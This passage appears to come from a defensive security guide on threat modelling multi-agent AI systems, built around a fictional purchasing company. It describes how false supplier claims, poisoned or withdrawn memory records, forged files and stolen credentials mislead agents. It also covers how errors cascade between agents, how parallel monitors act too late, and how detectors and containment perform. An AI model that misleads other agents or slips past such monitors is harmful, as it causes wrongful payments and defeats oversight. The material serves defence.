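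If the purchasing company cut its final delay from 15 minutes to 10 seconds, the attacker could still make up to 223 calls, because the company would need 11 minutes to notice the attack and revoke access.

A system can also revoke permissions when no one has noticed a problem. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which gives an agent a token for each part of a task and revokes it as soon as that part is finished. An attacker who takes over the agent later can't use permissions left over from earlier work.

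### Streams that continue after revocation

An A2A client can follow a task through a stream, a connection that stays open while the server sends updates. Lotfi and colleagues found that a client could keep receiving these updates after losing access. They classify this as a threat to confidentiality but don't describe an attack.

In one plausible attack, a thief uses the intake agent's stolen key to open a stream of updates from the pricing agent. The purchasing company notices and has the key revoked. The thief can't open another stream, but the updates continue on the first one because the server checked the key only when that stream opened. Short-lived tokens wouldn't help if the server never checked them again after opening the stream.

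The server could check the client's access before sending each update, or close all of the client's streams when its access ends. The first option adds a lookup to every update, while the second requires the server to record which credential opened each stream. A server's operator can do either without waiting for a change to A2A.

### Withdrawn records that memory still returns

Agents can also act on a rule that the company has withdrawn. Many memory systems keep old records for audits and mark them as no longer valid. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether that mark has any effect when an agent searches the memory. Unlike a poisoned memory, the old record comes from the company itself, so a provenance check would find nothing wrong.

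The researchers tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They stored an old rule and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the results to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the old rule allowed a software release after a single review. They used nine models and ran each combination ten times.

The main results come from Graphiti and mem0, the two systems that returned a record clearly marked as withdrawn. Graphiti did this by default, while mem0 did it only after the researchers turned off a filter. Both ranked the old rule above its replacement in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest that the search favoured the old rules because they tended to use more absolute wording. The agent saw only the text of the two rules, without their dates or status.

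| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Removing withdrawn records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The paper concludes that no system enforced revocation in every case, though the reasons differed. With its filter on, mem0 withheld records explicitly marked as expired, and no unsafe actions followed. When mem0 had to infer from ordinary text that one rule had replaced another, it marked the old rule in none of the nine scenarios. Zep marked the old rule in six but did not expose the mark to applications, so they couldn't filter by it.

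Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one, even if neither has a mark. It caught only 4 of 14 withdrawn records in Zep. An early version inferred which record was older from the order of the search results. In one test, it withheld the current rule, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. If the later version can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

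### When a second agent reads the same memory

A second agent may miss the first one's mistake if both rely on the same data store. Shen and colleagues tested this with an acting agent, a reviewer and a planner, all sharing one Graphiti store. The acting agent chose the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs, and the reviewer chose it too in 341 of those. The reviewer hadn't seen the acting agent's proposal, but its own query to the store returned the same outdated rule.

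The first agent's decision may not have caused all 341 mistakes. The three agents apparently used the same model in each run, and a given model usually made the same choice in a given scenario. The reviewer agreed with an unsafe choice 96.3% of the time when the first agent saved its decision and 81.7% of the time when it didn't. The shared rule and model probably explain most of the agreement, and the saved decision increased it somewhat. Filtering every agent's search results eliminated the unsafe choices.

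A saved decision can also get past the filter, because it is a new record that nobody has withdrawn. In a test with simulated tools, the first agent used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, and a second agent repeated the action in 42 of those 62. With the filter applied to its search, the second agent still repeated the action in 13.

How often the next agent makes an unsafe choice depends on how agents save their decisions. When unsafe decisions were written directly into the store, the next agent made an unsafe choice 71.6% of the time despite the filter. When decisions were saved through Graphiti's normal process, only 22 of 358 remained as active records, and the rate was 7.5%.

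The purchasing company should keep withdrawn records out of every agent's searches and record which rule each saved decision relied on. When it withdraws a rule, it can then find the decisions to review. This takes extra storage and staff time, and some of those decisions will turn out to be fine. For payments, the policy engine should apply the current rules from its own protected copy, so that an agent working from an old spending limit can't exceed the new one.

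### Two agents acting on the same invoice

Suppose the company runs two copies of the payment agent to handle a busy day, and both receive invoice 117. One copy checks that the invoice is unpaid, and the other does the same a second later, before the first has paid it. Both checks are correct, but the company pays the invoice twice.

Lotfi and colleagues list concurrent access among A2A's design flaws and say it threatens both integrity and confidentiality, but they don't describe an attack. In one possible case, two clients can send messages about the same task, and one withdraws permission to use a paid database while the other tells the agent to continue. If the agent has already checked the permission, it might still use the database.

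To prevent double payments, each payment agent should claim an invoice in a single step before paying it, so that a second agent's claim on the same invoice fails. Claims need to expire, because otherwise an invoice could remain claimed forever if the agent crashes. But an agent may still be waiting for the bank when its claim expires, and another agent could then pay the same invoice. If the bank supports it, the company should also send a unique ID for each invoice so that the bank can reject a second payment with the same ID.

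Spending limits have the same weakness. If the daily limit is €5,000 and two agents each request €4,000 at the same moment, the policy engine may approve both because it hasn't recorded either payment yet. It should reserve the money in the same step as the decision and release it if the payment fails.

### Monitors that report too late

A monitor that uses a language model to look for signs of an attack may take several seconds. Designers can avoid this delay by letting the agent continue while the monitor works. But if a three-second check and a half-second payment start together, the money leaves 2.5 seconds before the monitor reports the attack. Such a monitor can help detect attacks sooner, but it can't prevent the first harmful payment.

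Running a monitor in parallel is safe if the action waits for its result. Jiang and colleagues' software watches the page while the model is running, which adds almost no time, but the agent can't click until the software has checked for changes.

Another option is to have a model judge the result after each action. This could stop an agent from building on a mistake, but it can't undo a payment. It also needs another model call, and the judgement may vary from one run to the next.

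A company can test its monitor by delaying it for a minute and requesting a harmless test payment. If the payment goes through before the monitor responds, the monitor isn't controlling it. As with the policy engine, the system should fail closed if the monitor never responds.

Waiting for the monitor before every action would slow agents down. The company could let them read records and draft messages without waiting, but hold actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders. A longer hold also gives employees time to intervene. If every payment waits 30 minutes and the company takes 11 minutes to notice an attack and revoke access, it can still cancel all the payments the attacker requested.

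Holding payments makes urgent ones late, and someone has to be available to cancel the bad ones. It also widens the gap between the original check and the payment, so a supplier approved at the start of the 30-minute hold may no longer be approved at the end. The enforcement point therefore has to repeat the checks just before it releases the money.

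## How one compromise spreads through a system

Holding a payment gives the company time to cancel it, but the false account number may already be in other agents' prompts, notes and tasks. How far the number spreads depends on how the agents are connected, how readily each agent accepts its inputs, and whether anything corrects the agents.

### Three ways to spread

Suppose a supplier's email convinces the intake agent that an approved supplier has a new bank account. The false account can spread in three ways:

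- **By message:** the intake agent mentions the account to another agent. This affects only the agents that receive the message, usually for one task.
- **By shared state:** the intake agent saves the account in the store. Any agent that later reads the record may believe it, including agents the company hasn't built yet.
- **By delegated authority:** the intake agent asks the payment agent to pay. Only one more agent is involved, but that agent can move money.

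The number of affected agents is a poor measure of damage, because two are enough to empty an account if one of them can make payments from it.

Accidental errors spread in the same ways. For example, the intake agent might misread one digit of a genuine account number. A filter that looks for malicious text would miss this error, but a comparison with the supplier's signed contract would catch both a misread number and a fraudulent one. An attacker, however, can choose the wording and the entry point, and can try again after a failure.

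### Chains and branches

In a chain of agents, the chance that an error gets all the way through is the product of its chances of passing each step. Suppose an email has a 30% chance of fooling the intake agent. The intake agent then passes on the false account 90% of the time, the payment agent proposes the payment 90% of the time, and the policy engine allows half of these payments. The chance of a wrong payment is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 12%.

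Each hop's probability has to assume that the earlier hops succeeded. A policy engine that stops half of all bad payments might stop almost none of those caused by a false record if it looks up the account in that same record.

An error can also spread from one agent to several others. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, by Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), defines an amplification factor, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. It resembles R₀ in epidemiology, the number of people one infected person infects.

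If three agents read each compromised agent's output and each has a 0.4 chance of accepting the error, the factor is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. When the factor is above 1, the error can keep spreading as long as it reaches new agents, but the first few readers may all happen to reject it. With these numbers, the spread dies out 56% of the time.

If the chance is 0.2, the factor is 0.6 and the spread always dies out. The expected number of compromised agents, including the first, is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

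An agent may also receive the same error from several others. If it reads output from two compromised agents and has an independent 0.4 chance of accepting the error from each, its chance of accepting it from at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

### The epidemic threshold

Agents often read one another in loops, and an agent that has accepted an error may later drop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a model from epidemiology that allows for both. In each round, an agent that holds the error has a probability β of passing it to each reader and a probability δ of dropping it. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the error, then:

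next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

The product (∏) covers every agent j that agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already had the error and kept it, and the second is the chance that it has just accepted it. While few agents hold the error, the equation simplifies, and the error grows if:

βρ > δ

Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for each agent. An entry is 1 if the row's agent reads the column's agent, and 0 otherwise. Exposure multiplies by roughly ρ each round as the error circulates. The table below compares different arrangements of five agents, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3.

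| Arrangement | ρ | βρ | A small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | Dies out |
| One-way ring | 1 | 0.1 | Dies out |
| Star, where a hub exchanges messages with the other four | 2 | 0.2 | Dies out |
| Mesh, where everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.4 | Grows |

This is the branching rule in another form. An agent that drops the error with probability 0.3 per round keeps it for 3.3 rounds on average. An agent in the mesh has four readers, so it passes the error on about 4 × 0.1 × 3.3 = 1.3 times.

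A one-way chain can never exceed the threshold, but an error can still travel its whole length and cause a wrong payment at the end. Systems that resemble a pipeline, such as the purchasing system, also need the chain calculation.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to errors they planted in real agent frameworks. The fitted curves followed the observed ones closely, but δ was only 0 to 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error by themselves. The lowest β was 0.37. With values like these, every network that contains a loop is above the threshold, so the threshold can't help in choosing between such networks. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

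### Why agents fail together

These formulas assume that each attempt to mislead an agent succeeds or fails independently. Yang and colleagues point out that agents may share a model, a prompt, a search tool or a poisoned source, and so make the same mistakes.

Suppose an agent sends a false message to three readers, each of them forwards it to three more, and those do the same. That makes 40 agents, including the first. If each reader instead has an independent 20% chance of believing the message, and only those that believe it forward it, the expected number affected is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216, or about 2.2.

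Now suppose all 40 agents use the same model, and 20% of false messages fool that model every time. One message in five reaches all 40 agents, and the others stop at the first. The expected number of agents reached is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 1 = 8.8, four times as many as before. Testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference, because each agent would show a 20% failure rate in both cases.

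A malicious instruction's chance of passing each hop can also change as it spreads. Sharma and colleagues note that summarising may accidentally remove the instruction, or reword it so that later filters miss it.

### An error planted in six frameworks

To measure spread, Xie and colleagues put a believable but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that relied on the notice. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some systems where one agent was assigned to review the work.

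How fast the error spread depended on the network's shape. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it spread to all the workers at once after the hub accepted it. In meshes, it reached nearly every agent within three steps.

Where the error started mattered even more. In both star systems, an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A hub can also limit the spread of errors that start elsewhere.

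An outside attacker usually can't edit an agent's instructions, so Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims through ordinary messages. Claims with no apparent authority behind them rarely corrupted the final result, though they did so in 46.7% of runs in one setting. When the claims appeared to come from company policy or a security warning, they succeeded 77% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% of the time in CrewAI.

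CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology in this experiment, yet attacks succeeded far more often in LangGraph, so topology can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues warn that changing the architecture often alters message formats, shared state and authority at the same time, making it hard to tell which of them made the difference.

### Harm beyond the target

Rahman and colleagues built HARP to measure how much harm appears outside the part of a system that an attacker targets. HARP runs each request twice from the same database state, once normally and once under attack, and scores how much each agent's output changes. Amplification is the total change across all agents divided by the change in the targeted ones, so a value of 1 means the attack changed only the targeted agents' outputs.

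The test used a simulated finance company with seven specialist agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. The table shows averages for four kinds of attack, with no defence in place.

| What the attacker changed | Successful attacks | Harm in targeted agents | Harm in all agents | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.0% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several agents that back one another up | 68.7% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
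| Information that the agents share | 70.7% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Behaviour that is delayed or persists | 60.4% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

Attacks on one agent have the highest amplification ratio but the lowest total harm. The ratio is high because the harm in the targeted agent is so small. Rahman and colleagues note that when an attack targets several agents, the local harm is large from the start.

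The amplification ratio can also be misleading about defences. In one scenario, a defence cut the ratio from 3.44 to 1.52, but only because harm in the targeted agent rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Total harm stayed at 0.55. The defence did help, cutting successful attacks from 44% to 6%, but the ratio is poor evidence of that. Language models' wording also varies from run to run, which may account for some of the measured change.

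The success rate of attacks depended heavily on the compromised agent's role. Attacks that lowered a risk agent's ratings succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 44% for attacks that gave a false stock price and 42% for attacks that redirected a transfer. Other agents use the risk rating as evidence for their own decisions.

### What a report leaves out

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, examined a single handover. They wrote 180 questions about fictional events and put forged records among the genuine ones in a file store. A careful reader could spot a forgery because it was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

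A strong model either read the files itself or delegated the reading to another model, using the delegation built into the coding products Claude Code and Codex. The table shows the number of questions, out of 180, on which the forgery led to a wrong answer.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model delegates to weaker | Strong model delegates to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
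| Claude Code, signed note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, signed note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong model did almost no harm, so the problem was the weaker reader rather than delegation itself. In Claude Code's test with several forgeries, the weaker model's report mentioned the missing reference line in only 96 of 180 cases. The strong model then answered wrongly in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the other 84. Mentioning the missing line made no clear difference with the signed note, so its omission from the report can't fully explain the errors.

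The paper reports only two wrong answers in 1,080 direct readings by strong models, but this total excludes forgeries that often fooled them. One kind fooled Codex's strong model in 172 of 180 direct readings, which left little room for delegation to make the result worse.

In a simulated test by Wang and Mannby, an attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' results. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the source. The five models tested as aggregators repeated the misled worker's error in a combined 751 of 757 cases. When the models also received the source, they made no errors in 780 cases.

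An aggregator that receives only a false report has little reason to doubt it, so the 751 errors reflect missing evidence more than poor judgement. In the chain calculation, the false report's chance of passing this hop was over 99%, so adding another summariser would provide almost no protection.

### Detecting a cascade

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) detects cascades from changing patterns of influence rather than suspicious words. After each turn, the software estimates how well each agent's activity predicts what the others do next, through messages, memory, tools and other actions. It raises an alarm if influence grows while separate patterns of influence become more tightly linked, and further checks suggest that this is more than a brief burst of activity.

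They tested it on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones in each of four frameworks. The table compares several detectors on AutoGen, with false alarms limited to 5% of harmless runs for each detector.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| Language model that reads the complete record afterwards | 71.3% | Not applicable |
| BlindGuard, which analyses the network of messages | 64.5% | 52.1% |
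| Language model that reads the last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, which filters single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |

CASPIAN's AUROC was 0.942, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless run 94.2% of the time. Its results are less clear for agents that debate one another, where its catch rate is 84.2% in the comparison with other detectors but 71.8% to 76.1% in the breakdown by type of attack. The average catch rate can't be higher than the rate for every type of attack, so the lower range is a safer guide.

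Even a 5% false alarm rate creates a lot of work if attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks, CASPIAN would catch about nine and raise about 500 false alarms. Five turns may also be too late, because errors in Xie and colleagues' meshes reached nearly every agent within three steps.

Once CASPIAN raises an alarm, it tries to identify where the cascade started. In one test with AutoGen, it named the right agent 86% of the time. It was less accurate, at 65% to 73%, in finding the agents that passed the influence on.

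Venkatesh and colleagues think detection was easier in AutoGen because its communication is centralised, while Xie and colleagues treat AutoGen as a mesh. The purchasing company therefore can't tell from a framework's name how its agents are connected, and would have to record which agents read output from which others.

### Did the interaction cause the harm?

An analyst can check whether the interaction between two agents caused the harm by removing the link between them and rerunning the test with the same model, instructions, evidence and tools. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play. The rates in the table are invented to show what the analyst would see.

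| Role of interaction | Harm with the link | Harm without it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 40% | 40% | One agent working alone falls for the same email |
| Amplified | 40% | 10% | One agent sometimes falls for it, but a second agent's summary makes the claim more convincing |
| Composition-induced | 40% | 0% | Two harmless fragments become a harmful instruction when an agent combines them |
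| Structurally multi-agent | 40% | No meaningful comparison | Two agents collude |

Interaction can also amplify harm by making it last longer or reach an agent with more authority, even if harm occurs no more often. To test for collusion, the analyst has to keep both agents and change the relationship between them, perhaps by blocking their private channel.

The analyst also has to decide which agent does the work once the link is removed. In Wang and Mannby's test with several forgeries, the two linked agents gave 75 wrong answers. If the strong model takes over the reading, the number falls to 1, so the link appears to have caused nearly all the harm. If the weaker model does the whole job, the number rises to 136, so the link appears to have prevented harm. Both comparisons are valid, but they measure the link's effect against different alternatives.

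One rerun isn't enough, because agents vary. When Wang and Mannby measured the same fact twice, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

Few researchers make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that studied inherited or amplified harm, only six included a single-agent comparison. An overlapping group of 36 studied effects with no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of those varied the relationship in question. The remaining works may well demonstrate real attacks, but they don't establish how much the interaction contributed.

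HARP's clean run removes the attack and keeps every link. Comparing against it can show that an attack changed other agents' outputs, but not whether one agent doing all seven jobs would have caused less harm.

The audit also found that 13 works calculated an attack success rate but didn't all count the same thing. A success might mean one fooled agent, one harmful message or one failed run. A 60% rate in one work and a 30% rate in another therefore don't show which system is safer.

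### When more agents help

Interaction can also reduce risk. In the same test with several forgeries, putting a strong model above the weaker reader cut wrong answers from 136 to 75. The pair was safer than its weakest member, which contradicts the paper's title.

Independent reviewers can help too. If three agents each make errors 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the extra agents add expense without reducing errors.

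A checking agent is most useful when it has its own access to the evidence. In Wang and Mannby's simulations, a checking agent that quoted the source eliminated errors in all three models they tried to protect, while one that stated the right answer without quoting the source did so in only two.

Warning the checker that the store might be unreliable may also be enough in some cases. In a test with working agents and real files, 15 of 40 answers were wrong without a check. Requiring a quotation from the original record reduced this to three, and the warning reduced it to one. The difference is too small to show which works better. For payments, a quotation has the advantage that ordinary code can compare it with the record.

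### Containment

The branching calculation gives a rough comparison of containment measures. Suppose each compromised agent has three readers, each with a 0.4 chance of believing it, so it compromises 1.2 more agents on average. A source check that halves the chance of belief lowers this average to 0.6, for an expected total of 2.5 affected agents, including the first. Removing one reader instead lowers it to 0.8, for an expected total of five.

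**Quarantine** cuts a suspicious agent off from the others. The company should also block records that the agent recently wrote, because other agents could still read them. An attacker might make a healthy agent look suspicious to get the company to shut it down. Critical jobs therefore need a backup, such as an employee who can make urgent payments.

**Checks against the source** look for contradictions before an error spreads. In HARP, a defence called IntegrityGuard compares each agent's output with its task and its tool results. It cut the success rate of attacks on shared information from 70.7% to 4.7%, but the share of harmless requests the system handled properly fell from 97.3% to 67.3%.

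Xie and colleagues' defence splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends any that contradict the confirmed claims back to the agent that wrote them. Its three modes differ in how they treat unknown claims.

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
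| Pass unknown claims with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Check unknown claims from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Check all unknown claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

These figures are averages, and in the worst setting, the mode that uses the fewest resources kept the error out of only 58.3% of final results. The checks also depend on a trusted body of knowledge, which wouldn't contain a new supplier's bank details.

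Checking claims barely helped when the software couldn't also block them. When Xie and colleagues let their software check claims but not stop them, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The checks still used nearly five times as many tokens.

**Circuit breakers** stop a whole type of action when something unusual happens. If more than three suppliers' accounts changed within an hour, the purchasing company could suspend all payments until an employee had investigated. It could do this without knowing which agent was compromised. But four genuine changes within an hour would also stop payments, and an attacker who changed one account a day wouldn't trigger the suspension.

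### Rollback and recovery

Rollback returns data to an earlier state. Jing and colleagues note that this is much harder once agents share memory.

Suppose the intake agent saves a false bank account number in a supplier's record on Monday. On Tuesday, the payment agent pays an invoice to that account and saves a note that the account works. On Wednesday, the company discovers the fraud, quarantines the intake agent and corrects the supplier's record. The payment agent's note remains, and another agent could read it and conclude that the corrected account number is wrong.

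The company could restore the whole store to its state on Sunday. That would remove the note, but it would also erase two days of genuine updates, including the marks showing which invoices have been paid. The payment agent might then pay those invoices again. A rollback also can't recover money that has already left the bank.

Yang and colleagues therefore treat recovery as a separate task from containment. The company has to find everything that came from the false account, revoke any permissions based on it, repair the affected records and confirm that the system is safe again. Provenance records make the first step much easier. For the last step, the company could give the agents a test invoice from the same supplier and check which account they propose to pay.

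Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment, probably partly because spread is easier to measure. A researcher can count affected agents at the end of a run, but a recovery test needs lasting data, a record of what came from what, and a definition of the correct final state. HARP, for example, resets its database between runs, which makes comparisons fair but leaves nothing to recover. Of the 20 works in the audit that examined complete records of agents' activity, only one also reported a graph of how the events depended on one another.

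## A worked threat model, from diagram to ranked risks

The purchasing company can now combine these threats into one threat model. It starts from the system as first built, without the countermeasures suggested so far. The probabilities and sums of money below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Assets, adversaries and assumptions

The company first lists what it wants to protect and what would count as a failure.

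| Asset | Failure |
|---|---|
| €250,000 in the bank account | Money goes to someone the company doesn't owe |
| Supplier records | An important field becomes false |
| Confidential prices and contract terms | An outsider learns them |
| Ability to pay on time | A genuine supplier waits past the due date |
| Log | An investigator can't trace a payment back to its origin |

It then describes four adversaries:

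- **A fraudster** can send emails as often as they like but has no login.
- **A dishonest pricing company**, or someone who has taken over its agent, sees every question and chooses every answer.
- **An intruder in the shared store** can edit any record there.
- **A thief** has a copy of the payment agent's bank credential.

The company also writes down its assumptions. It assumes that its finance employees are honest, though they make mistakes, that the bank carries out payments correctly, and that the policy engine's software applies its rules correctly. It doesn't assume that the facts the software reads are correct. The threat model doesn't cover attacks that break these assumptions, such as fraud by a finance employee, so the company needs other protection against them.

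### The interactions

The original diagram has seven flows and ends at the policy engine's decision. The company adds an eighth, from the enforcement point to the bank, because the money leaves through it.

| Sender | Receiver | What crosses | Whose authority applies | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Intake agent | Email | The supplier's, which doesn't extend to the company's records | Sender's address |
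| Intake agent | Pricing agent | Question, then answer | The company's, as a customer | Customer's key |
| Intake agent | Shared store | Supplier records and notes | The intake agent's | Agent's login |
| Intake agent | Payment agent | Task with an invoice number | The intake agent's | Agent's login |
| Shared store | Payment agent | Supplier record | The payment agent's right to read | Agent's login |
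| Payment agent | Policy engine | Proposed payment, then decision | The payment agent's | Supplier is approved, amount matches an unpaid invoice, account matches the record |
| Shared store | Policy engine | Supplier's status and account | The policy engine's right to read | Engine's login |
| Enforcement point | Bank | Payment | The company's | Bank credential |

If the intake agent copies bank account details from an email into the store, it makes the change with its own authority instead of the supplier's. None of the eight checks verifies where the details came from.

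### The main threats

Using the methods for listing threats described earlier, the company arrives at eight main entries. Each one depends on an assumption that could fail.

| Kind of interaction | Threat | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-to-agent | **Inflated price:** the pricing agent vouches for a price that is too high | The pricing agent answers honestly |
| Agent-to-agent | **Duplicate task:** an email leads the intake agent to request a second payment | The intake agent's tasks reflect what the company wants |
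| Agent-to-data | **Poisoned record:** the intake agent saves a false bank account | The intake agent saves only true information |
| Agent-to-data | **Leaked terms:** the intake agent reads confidential terms and repeats them to the pricing agent | An agent that may read something may also pass it on |
| Agent-to-policy | **Shared source:** the policy engine checks an account against the record the attacker changed | The check is independent of the agents |
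| Agent-to-policy | **Split payments:** several payments stay under the limit separately but exceed it together | The engine can judge each payment alone |
| Agent-to-policy | **Outdated status:** an employee suspends a supplier after the check but before the payment | Facts stay true until the agent acts |
| All three | **Stolen credential:** a thief contacts the bank directly | Every payment goes through the enforcement point |

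### One path from email to payment

The poisoned record and the shared source look like separate entries, but together they make a complete attack path:

1. A fraudster writes to the company in the name of an approved pump supplier and says that the supplier has a new bank account. The email needs no hidden instruction, only a believable lie.
2. The intake agent saves the new account in the supplier's record. Suppose this happens 30% of the time.
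3. The real supplier sends an invoice for €4,000, and the intake agent passes it on. The payment agent reads the record and proposes a payment to the fraudster's account. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this happens before anyone corrects the record.
4. The policy engine confirms that the supplier is approved, the invoice is unpaid and the account matches the record. It allows the payment.
5. The enforcement point sends the payment to the bank.

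An analyst who had tested the policy engine with wrong account numbers might have found that it missed only 5% of them. Treating the check as independent, the analyst would calculate:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0075

That is less than a 1% chance of success. But in those tests, the supplier's record was correct and only the proposed payment was wrong. Here the record itself is wrong, so the account always matches and the engine misses every case:

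0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15

The path is therefore 20 times as likely to succeed as the analyst thought. As in any chain of agents, the last factor has to be the probability that the final step succeeds given that the earlier steps did.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* that the chance of allowing an unsafe action is at most the chance that the policy engine has wrong facts plus the chance that it decides wrongly when its facts are right. Testing the engine's rules reduces only the second. In their test, 44 of 842 unsafe actions went ahead without restriction, which they attribute to wrong or missing information, such as a mislabelled document.

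### Likelihood and impact

To decide which threats to treat first, the company can multiply how often it expects each one to succeed by the loss from each success. If fraudsters try the false account four times a year and succeed 15% of the time, the company can expect 0.6 successes a year.

| Threat | Expected successes per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | 0.02 | €250,000 | €5,000 |
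| Poisoned record | 0.6 | €4,000 | €2,400 |
| Leaked terms | 6 | €300 | €1,800 |

The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. If the real supplier doesn't complain until four invoices have gone to the wrong account, each success costs €16,000 and the expected loss from a poisoned record rises to €9,600, making that the top risk. An average also doesn't show how bad a single loss could be. If losing €250,000 would bankrupt the company, it should deal with the stolen credential first, even if a theft is likely only once in 50 years.

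Tripathi and colleagues also account for controls by multiplying each threat's likelihood and impact by the share of the risk that each control leaves. If two controls each stop 80% of attacks, the remaining share is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Multiplying the shares repeats the analyst's mistake if the controls share a weakness. Two checks that read the same false record would fail together, leaving 20%. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar failure when an attacker compromises both an agent and the agent that checks its work.

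In the system that Tripathi and colleagues propose, a low risk score can never override a rule that forbids an action. This limits the harm from a bad estimate.

### Attack trees

An attack tree puts a harm at the top, the attacker's possible routes to it below, and the steps of each route below those. Any one route is enough to cause the harm. To estimate the probability that a route succeeds, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of its steps, as for a chain of agents.

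Here is a small tree for an attacker who tries three routes:

- **The company makes a wrong payment**
  - **False account:** the intake agent saves it (0.3), the payment agent uses it (0.5) and the policy engine allows it (1). Total: 0.15
  - **Duplicate task:** the intake agent requests a second payment (0.3) and the policy engine fails to notice that the invoice is already paid (0.05). Total: 0.015
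  - **Inflated price:** the intake agent accepts the pricing agent's answer (0.4) and no employee questions the price (0.1). Total: 0.04

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.85 × 0.985 × 0.96) = 0.196

The false account and the duplicate task both begin with an email that misleads the same model, so they probably aren't independent. This kind of dependence between routes lowers the total, because they tend to succeed together. If every successful duplicate task came with a successful false account, the total would be 18.4%. Dependence between steps within a route raises the risk, as it did with the policy check, and can have a much larger effect.

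Analysts can also estimate how much effort each step would take an attacker. Sending an email takes almost none, while taking over the pricing company's agent might take weeks of skilled work. Most attackers would try the email first, so protecting only the harder route would achieve little.

The tree includes only the routes the analyst listed. It leaves out the intruder in the shared store and the thief with the bank credential, so 19.6% understates the total risk.

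### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates weaknesses in agent systems from 0 to 10. In March, Huang (2026) announced the current version in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The starting point is a score from version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate the severity of software flaws. AIVSS then adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make the flaw worse:

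Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

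One of OWASP's examples resembles the poisoned record, although the attacker is an employee with high privileges. The employee corrupts the database that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent then leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factor total is 7.5:

Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9

The uplift moves the flaw from the Medium band (4.0 to 6.9) to the High band (7.0 to 8.9). With strong protection, the score would be 5.9, which is Medium.

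If a low CVSS score gets a large uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or requiring more human approval, rather than focusing on the software flaw. For the purchasing company, this means preventing the intake agent from changing bank accounts, because no software patch would stop it from accepting false claims.

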